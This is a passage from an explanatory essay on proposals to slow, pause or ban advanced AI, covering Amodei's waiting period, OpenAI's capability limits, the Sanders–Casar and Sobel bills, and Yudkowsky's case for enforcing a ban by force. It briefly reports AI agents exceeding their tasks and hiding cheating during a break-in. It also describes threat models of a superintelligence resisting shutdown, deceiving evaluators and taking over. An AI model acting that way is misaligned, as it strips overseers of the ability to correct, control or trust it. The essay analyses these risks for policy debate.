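Individual states could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

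The waiting period, the newest of these ideas, responds to the worry that AI development could become a runaway process. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The intervals are then 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. However many generations there are, the intervals add up to less than 12 months, so on paper progress becomes infinitely fast within a year. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity would slow progress long before that.

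With a 90-day wait added to every interval, the intervals still shrink, but never below 90 days, so the company can build at most about four generations a year that each draw on the one before. A 60-day wait allows about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26, which hardly limits the pace today. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei sees 14 days as enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

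The wait limits how often AI can improve AI, but not how large each improvement is. A company could also keep using its older models while it waited. The fifth element would have to deal with a very large jump between two generations, and Amodei's proposal for that element is much less specific.

METR's findings suggest that the process has begun. WPXI reports that METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company's models were getting better at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. A doubling of speed in a year is far from the runaway example, although that example also begins with a single halving of the time needed.

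### Why Amodei would not stop

One of Amodei's three reasons against a pause is the benefits of AI, which are personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown would also delay such cures, though by less than a full stop would, so to support one he has to believe that the added safety is worth some of the deaths Andreessen attributes to slowing AI.

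He worries that authoritarian states might build AI first, which limits how far he can slow down. He says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Yet in his September essay he hopes to gain a year or two, and a slowdown of that length would use up the entire lead if China carried on at full speed. He would therefore restrict China's access to chips and do more to prevent the theft of American models. He also wants China's cooperation, which the restrictions make harder to get. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

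Amodei's belief that safe AI is possible is his most important reason, because without it his other two reasons would not justify building AI. He says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it is possible, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. The sequel does argue that risk depends on choices, such as how carefully a company trains a model and whether it holds back one that looks wrong. That shows that people can reduce the risk, but not that they can reduce it enough.

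Amodei justifies running an AI company despite his worries with a strategy he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts safer practices and competition pushes other companies to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks the benefits don't justify the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

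### Altman and Brockman's limit

A few hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Brockman published theirs through OpenAI. They focus on how far AI should eventually go, whereas Amodei is chiefly concerned with how fast it improves. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They want society to decide how much more intelligent than people AI should become, and they would let that limit rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor what the models do.

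They favour setting the thresholds using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the *i*-th correct token a probability *pᵢ*, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 would therefore have a perplexity of 10. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", and OpenAI has agreed to publish its scores over time.

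The measure has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who presented the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its scores on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A limit relative to people would also need a human score on the same scale, which the essay doesn't provide.

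The two proposals differ most over who decides. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want shared standards and give governments no specific role. Their essay doesn't say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement without penalties will probably fail. In the post carried by NDTV Profit, Altman himself calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. The plans do overlap. Both would make companies prove their safeguards before going further, and Amodei welcomed the perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure.

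### What the companies held back

The companies' own delays in 2026 were mostly short or partial. The table draws on their statements and on Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Release in June |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September; its November essay gives no length | The essay doesn't say what restarted |
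| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Research on safety, security and alignment |

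OpenAI had already paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, The Straits Times reports, and says it will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most. Anthropic has used the time partly to move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News. The company also says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated machines, which makes their weights harder to steal. These are real changes if the company's account is accurate, but better security mainly protects a model from theft and does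 less to show whether the model is safe.

### Does slowing down serve the leaders?

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, objects that a slowdown benefits the firms already ahead. The timing of Amodei's essays invites that suspicion. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race in September and preparing to go public. It listed on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, and Amodei's sequel followed 11 days later. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches admits that other things were moving the price, since funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day. Still, investors didn't treat the delay as a heavy cost.

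Whether Amodei's law would protect the leading developers depends on how Congress wrote it. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, would delay whoever was ahead and help the others catch up. Audits and risk assessments would probably have the opposite effect, because a small developer would spend a larger share of its budget on them. A threshold that companies could cross only with proven safeguards would favour those with large safety teams.

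Tech Trenches also complains that no outsider can confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date for pretraining and only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. The post does cite, as evidence of the delay, the prospectus filed on 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors that it was delaying pretraining for "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic had already disclosed it when Amodei presented it as an act of leadership.

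Amodei has a partial defence against the charge of self-interest. He says that holding Mythos back until June probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months, which would be odd for a purely self-interested company. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, whatever its motives. Amodei largely concedes the point, writing in a passage quoted by thezvi that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's question is a bigger problem for Altman and Brockman, whose limits would rest on an agreement between the companies.

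### Too vague, too slow or too little

Zitron's complaint that nobody had explained what a slowdown meant was fair in September, but it is less fair now that Amodei has proposed a waiting period and Anthropic has announced a delay, both with figures that people can check or dispute. The complaint still applies to the capability thresholds, because neither Amodei nor OpenAI has said what level of capability the first threshold should be set at.

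People who want faster progress object instead that pacing wastes time. Rao answers that a bad accident could lead to a ban, which would waste far more. If such an accident would lead to a ten-year ban, or about 520 weeks, a six-week delay across the whole field saves time on average if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than about 1.2 percentage points. This argument should appeal even to someone who gives no weight to extinction, but it assumes that governments would respond to an accident with a long ban. The Hugging Face break-in didn't lead to one, so the accident would presumably have to be much worse.

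Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, objects that slowing down leaves the danger in place, since the companies would still be heading for superintelligence. Amodei answers that the risk depends on how people build it, so superintelligence that arrives later can be safer. A delay makes it safer only if researchers can solve the safety problems in the extra time. If they need five years and dangerous systems are two years away, a slowdown that adds two years still leaves them a year short. The fifth element of Amodei's law would cover that case by blocking a model whose safeguards had not kept up. If adequate safeguards never came, the block would amount to a ban, and he and Miotti would disagree about little except who judges the safeguards.

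## Pausing development or banning superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that adequate safeguards will arrive in time, even if the companies slow down. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue for a worldwide halt. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, Yudkowsky recalls that he once thought anything very intelligent would automatically be nice, and that he grasped the size of the problem around 2003. MIRI spent years on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the ends its makers intend. It eventually concluded that nobody would solve the problem before AI became too powerful, and turned to warning the public.

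### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book starts from the fact that developers train AI models rather than design them, a process Yudkowsky compares to growing an organism. Engineers understand the training procedure, but they can learn little from it about the model it produces. Nobody can work out a model's goals by looking at the billions of numbers that make it up.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that developers cannot reliably set a model's aims. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later, when the system meets new situations or gains new options. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People acquired a taste for sweet things because sweetness used to signal energy, and then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. A superintelligence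 might likewise want something that only resembled what its makers rewarded. Yudkowsky distinguishes a superintelligence that obeys orders, one that runs the world benevolently and one that leads a good life of its own. Soares thinks it is too early to argue about which to build, because nobody can aim an AI at any of them in a way that would last as it grew into a superintelligence.

A system with strange aims would have reason to harm people, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and no interruptions. It would resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, since, as Soares puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." It would also take the energy and materials that people live on, killing them as a side effect.

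The authors expect people to lose that conflict. Intelligence gave humans their power over other animals, and a machine could think thousands of times faster than a person and never sleep. They don't claim to know how it would win, but a beginner playing a chess champion can safely predict the result without knowing the champion's moves. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because a chess player only has to think, while a takeover requires factories, electricity and experiments that take time however clever the planner is. A superintelligence would at first depend on people for all of these, although it could pay or deceive them into helping.

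Finally, the authors say that a system strong enough to defeat everyone has to work the first time. Engineers usually learn from failures, and they can learn from a model too weak to do much damage, but nobody can try out the situation with the stronger system beforehand.

Most critics attack the claim about aims. Amodei rejects it, saying that safe AI is possible. In a 2025 review, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers can test a model in thousands of invented situations and retrain it, whereas evolution could not check how people would behave in future surroundings and correct them. Today's models also do what people ask most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that passing an ethics test shows that a model knows which answers people want, but is little evidence of what it will pursue once it no longer needs their approval.

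That reply depends heavily on there being no second attempt. If AI improves in small steps, the last model that people can control will closely resemble the first one they can't, so what researchers learn from the earlier model should mostly apply to the later one. A sudden jump in ability would make those lessons much less reliable, which is why recursive self-improvement worries people on both sides. Both sides can also cite the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents did things nobody had asked for and, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), tried to hide their cheating, but people survived the failure and could study it.

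Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is hard for Yudkowsky to meet. Yudkowsky says he can predict where AI development ends but not the path it takes, and a prediction about the endpoint alone can't be checked until it is too late to matter. He admits that the path has surprised him. For example, as late as 2015 he would have dismissed the idea that confusing English sentences could defeat a computer's security. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, for instance by checking whether a method that corrects a small model's aims also works on a much larger one.

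The case for stopping doesn't require the certainty in the book's title. Suppose a sceptic gives each of the four premises only a 30% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. Under the most generous earlier estimate of AI's health benefits, a six-month delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points, or 1 in 530. The delay would therefore have to remove nearly a quarter of the sceptic's 0.81% risk. It is doubtful that six months could do that, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, because they don't think the problem is six months from a solution.

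Their own remedy is far stricter. They want an international treaty that stops work towards superintelligence everywhere, and they suggest in the book that nobody should hold more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Their prediction covers only superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so the halt could in principle end if the science of AI became much better.

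### From a six-month pause to an indefinite one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter with a much smaller demand, that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the text reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The signatories wanted to use the time to work on shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Musk, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell.

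No leading company paused, and Musk launched xAI that July. Several company heads have since said that they would hold back if others did too. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office for a separate bill against new data centres. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The others have not stopped, so neither man has had to act on this.

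The companies had also made promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta as saying that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if they could not operate a technology safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The release says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That is harsh on OpenAI, which had held back its largest reinforcement learning run a few weeks earlier, but each company still decides for itself when its promise applies.

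PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, turned the letter's demand into a lasting campaign. Its volunteers protest and lobby politicians in several countries. They want a treaty to ban training general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that the models are safe. Companies have since surpassed GPT-4 by so much that the same treaty would now stop nearly all work on new general-purpose models.

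On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), signatories included Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's models.

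The statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, address different concerns. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the public could still refuse it because it would take people's jobs or concentrate power. So people who don't fear extinction can support the statement too. But it doesn't specify how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus, or whether buy-in means a referendum, an opinion poll or a vote in parliament. People can sign it whether they expect the conditions to be met in five years or never.

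By September 2026 the institute was asking for measures that each country could take by itself. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences to develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Countries would deny market access to companies that failed basic safety requirements.

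*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks went further on 18 November, calling for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and he had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before he spoke. He would exempt models that produce speech and narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling inference, and would spend the pause making existing models more reliable, closing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

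Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but says that the companies blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". His exemptions would let AlphaFold-like models and medical uses of chatbots continue, which answers much of the argument about lives lost to delay. He added that the leading developers other than Google assign few people to healthcare, in some cases one or none, because their income comes from coding. That weakens the claim that each month of frontier training brings cures closer, although a more capable general model might still speed up medical research done outside these companies. Max Hodak, another panel member, objected that enforcing such a ban would require a surveillance state.

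### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

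The threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Amazon trained Ergo on 20 trillion tokens, as supposed earlier, the pause would not have covered it. The same model would cross the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens.

Violating the permanent ban would carry a prison term of up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could force it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others abroad from building one.

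The bill's weak point is that the pause ends on an administrative condition. The department could fill its posts and publish its rules without any progress on the scientific problems. A president could also end the pause quickly with lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The 2025 statement's conditions are vaguer, but they at least concern safety.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", Cappelletti reports. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit but asked for a more measured approach and did not endorse the ban. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, but it has little chance in a Congress that has struggled to pass much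 milder rules.

### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. Miotti's group ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not back the bill, so it is unlikely to become law.

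ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* proposes a ban with no end date rather than a pause. Developing a superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order the destruction of the model's weights.

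Most of the bill concerns what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need or produce on the way to superintelligence. They come in three groups:

- Resources, starting with compute. Large suppliers would keep a register of customers, how much each one uses and for what purpose.
- Skills, namely breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving them, such as filtering the training data.
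- "Accelerants", starting with automated AI research. Doing this intentionally would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

The last group would affect companies immediately. Under the bill, AI may help with AI research if a person has specified or approved the aims and methods before each important stage. Engineers at Google DeepMind in London would appear to comply if they checked a model's plan before letting it write the code, but might not if they let the model pick the next experiment and run it overnight.

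The rule on skills could apply to people whom few supporters of a ban want to punish. A security firm might train a model to break into its clients' networks to find and repair weak points. The bill treats work designed to improve that skill as work towards superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence.

The Home Secretary could send inspectors into company premises and order an activity to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule. The government would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject twice a year. The offences would cover only work carried out or directed in the United Kingdom.

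| Proposal | What would stop | Where | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All leading developers | The calendar, after at least six months |
| PauseAI | Training of general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4 | Worldwide, by treaty | Proof of safety |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence, with strict limits on chips | Worldwide, by treaty | A far better science of AI |
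| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Hendrycks, 2026 | The largest training runs, except for narrow models | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | United States | A staffed department with clear rules |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | United States, then by agreement elsewhere | Only repeal |
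| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | United Kingdom, then by treaty elsewhere | Only repeal |

### Writing superintelligence into law

Sanders and Casar published two definitions of superintelligence in three weeks, both comparing AI with people. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition arguably included chatbots already on sale, which write, translate and program at least as well as most people. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers AI that exceeds people "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

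The new wording still leaves open which people and which domains count. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 70 but the leading experts at only 20. The model would be an illegal superintelligence if compared with average adults but not if compared with experts, and companies and prosecutors would each argue for the comparison that suited them.

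Both American drafts also include a test of whether a system could disempower humanity. This comes closer to what people fear, but no regulator can check it by letting a system actually do so. Officials would have to rely on simulations, and a deceptive model might recognise those and behave well.

Sobel's bill defines a superintelligence without comparing it to people, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An obedient superintelligence would still be illegal, since the definition covers what a system can do, regardless of its goals. But it may also cover an adaptive hacking program that could shut down police communications and do nothing else. An earlier amendment by Sobel, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, used different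 wording, referring to systems that can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. This makes the term less useful, because a federal ban on superintelligence would have to distinguish the systems it prohibits from the AI that every agency uses.

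A ban's timing is a more serious problem than its wording. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, a law that applies only after someone has built and tested such a system comes too late.

Their answer is to regulate the steps that come before it. Nuclear inspectors similarly track enriched uranium rather than waiting for a finished bomb. Compute is the easiest of these steps to measure, because a company knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take. However, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then in three years developers could do with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁵ today. A US Senate bill of 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times Sanders and Casar's, and let Congress approve a different definition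 later, according to CongressDocket. Sobel's bill lets ministers add new precursors by regulation.

Dangerous skills are a better warning sign than compute, but they are harder to measure and some already exist. Casar says the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign listed in the summary. The difference matters because agents that hid their cheating during the Hugging Face break-in arguably deceived people already, so a strict reading would ban current models. Casar, however, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

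These problems don't make a ban unworkable. Courts already apply terms that no legislature has defined exactly, such as "negligence" and "monopoly", and a licensing regulator can settle many doubtful cases before a company spends any money. Vagueness is harder to excuse in criminal law, because people facing 20 years or life in prison should be able to tell beforehand what is forbidden. A compute threshold meets that standard, unlike the phrase "most domains". A workable law would probably attach its heaviest penalties to measurable acts, such as an unlicensed training run, and leave the judgement about superintelligence to the regulator.

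### Why other countries might agree

Even a perfectly defined ban would bind only the countries that adopted it. Casar says that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries join. Supporters of a ban think those countries would have good reason to join. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that it is in no state's interest for anyone to build an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, points out that countries agreed on nuclear arms in the 1980s, and that 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

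Browne's argument would turn the race into an assurance game, because winning is worth nothing if whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it. But the argument will affect governments' choices only if they believe it, and Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Chemical Weapons Convention is also an easier case than a ban on superintelligence, because few countries expected chemical weapons to make them rich or cure diseases. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of controlling a superintelligence will be tempted to cheat and will suspect others of cheating.

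In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and make agreements with other countries, without a global regulator. The coalition would use Western control over advanced chips to check compliance, and would back the agreements with "credible deterrence". Miotti doesn't say what would happen to a country that kept developing superintelligence anyway, whereas Yudkowsky has said that states should be willing to destroy such a country's data centre from the air.

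## Force to uphold a ban

Yudkowsky first said this in TIME on 29 March 2023, in reply to the open letter for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. AI research had taken more than 60 years to get that far, and he wrote that making a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half as long. A halt would therefore have to last decades, and he described how governments would need to enforce it.

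### What the TIME article proposed

Yudkowsky's proposed halt would be worldwide and have no end date, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down all large training runs and all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. They would cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and agree to keep the banned work from moving abroad. Yudkowsky could imagine exempting systems trained only on problems in biology, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

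The most disputed passage is about countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed such a country was building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a war less than a broken moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

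Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is a common reading of Yudkowsky's article. It is harsh, but the article does rank the two dangers in that order. Other readers went further and accused Yudkowsky of wanting to drop nuclear bombs on data centres, which he soon denied on Twitter. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He accepted the risk that the other side would retaliate and start a nuclear war. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and said countries should announce in advance what would make them fight, because both world wars began partly through unclear warnings.

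Yudkowsky repeated this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, using the example of North Korea, which is thought to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell it that this terrified the United States and China, and that they would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would not call off the strike for fear of one.

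His book with Soares proposes the same policy. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, quotes its demand that a coalition destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. The book also claims that the measures would make little difference to most people's daily lives. That is plausible while the ban holds, since few people own a data centre, but it would be false if a strike started a war.

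### Does every law rest on force?

Yudkowsky's defenders say that he only described honestly what any serious treaty involves. His 2026 essay begins with the example of taxes. The state fines people who don't pay, jails those who ignore the fine, and may shoot those who try to escape from jail. Most people see a difference between a tax office and a gang, because a taxpayer can learn the rule and avoid the punishment. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He thinks that politicians who support a treaty without mentioning how states would enforce it hide part of what it involves, and that voters should know all of it before they decide.

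The comparison works well for a company that breaks its own country's law, fairly well for a state that signs a treaty and then cheats, and badly for a state that never signed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that its proposal goes well beyond a treaty "with teeth", since the threat applies to countries whether or not they join. Most treaties bind only the states that accept them. A poor country that built a large data centre for medical research could face an attack for breaking a rule it had no part in making.

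Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance threatening outsiders would be extraordinary, but he said a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible. He cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and Iraq went on to pursue a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

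Such a strike would also be hard to justify under international law. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, or when the Security Council authorises it. Supporters could ask the Council to treat an unmonitored data centre as a threat to peace, and it might agree in North Korea's case if all five permanent members feared superintelligence. But each of the five can veto a resolution, so the Council would never authorise a strike on a Russian or American data centre. The coalition would be acting on its own judgement against those countries, which Yudkowsky's distinction between law and violence was meant to exclude.

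The coalition would also have to obey its own rule. One reader of the 2026 essay replied that states can be as capricious as private attackers, especially when their leaders make exceptions for themselves. If the United States kept a secret military project while threatening others, its use of force would be neither predictable nor fair. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on his refusal to exempt armies, which is probably the part the great powers would find hardest to accept.

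### When a strike would save lives

Suppose that a government already believes a project might kill everyone, and has to decide whether to bomb it. Let *p* be the chance that the project kills everyone if nobody intervenes, and *e* the chance that a strike prevents this. Let *q* be the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity that such a war would kill. Without a strike, the expected share of humanity killed is *p*. With a strike, it is about *p*(1 − *e*) + *qf*. The strike lowers expected deaths only if

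*p* × *e* > *q* × *f*

If *q* = 5% and *f* = 0.3, so that a nuclear war would kill about 2.4 billion people, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%. If the strike is certain to remove the danger (*e* = 1), *p* must exceed 1.5%. If it has a one in five chance of doing so (*e* = 0.2), *p* must exceed 7.5%. The table gives the minimum *p* in other cases, with *f* still at 0.3. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of any of them.

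| Chance that the strike removes the danger (*e*) | *q* = 1% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 3% | 12% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 30% |

Yudkowsky puts *p* close to 100%, so he could accept up to a two-thirds chance of nuclear war even if a strike had only a one in five chance of working. The sceptic who gave each premise of his book a 30% chance, for a total risk of 0.81%, should refuse a strike with a 5% risk of nuclear war even if it were certain to work. Most of the disagreement over airstrikes therefore comes from disagreement over how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would raise *f* enough to at least double every figure in the table.

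The inequality counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, while a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so giving weight to future people lowers the *p* at which a strike would be justified. The inequality also omits deaths from the strike itself or from a conventional war, and any benefits the project might have brought, all of which count against a strike.

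The value of *e* also depends on whether the project can continue after the bombs hit the building. The owner might have copied the model's weights elsewhere, or might rebuild underground, as Iraq's later programme suggests. If the strike only delays the project, the coalition has to use the delay well or strike again. If each strike carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, five strikes carry a combined risk of about 23%.

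The inequality also compares a strike with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war could first cut off the country's chip supply, impose sanctions or offer it some of the benefits of a shared safety programme. They could also spend far more on safety research, which might lower *p* for every project. A strike has to beat the best of these options, so the figures in the table are only minimum requirements, and meeting them would not show that a strike is wise.

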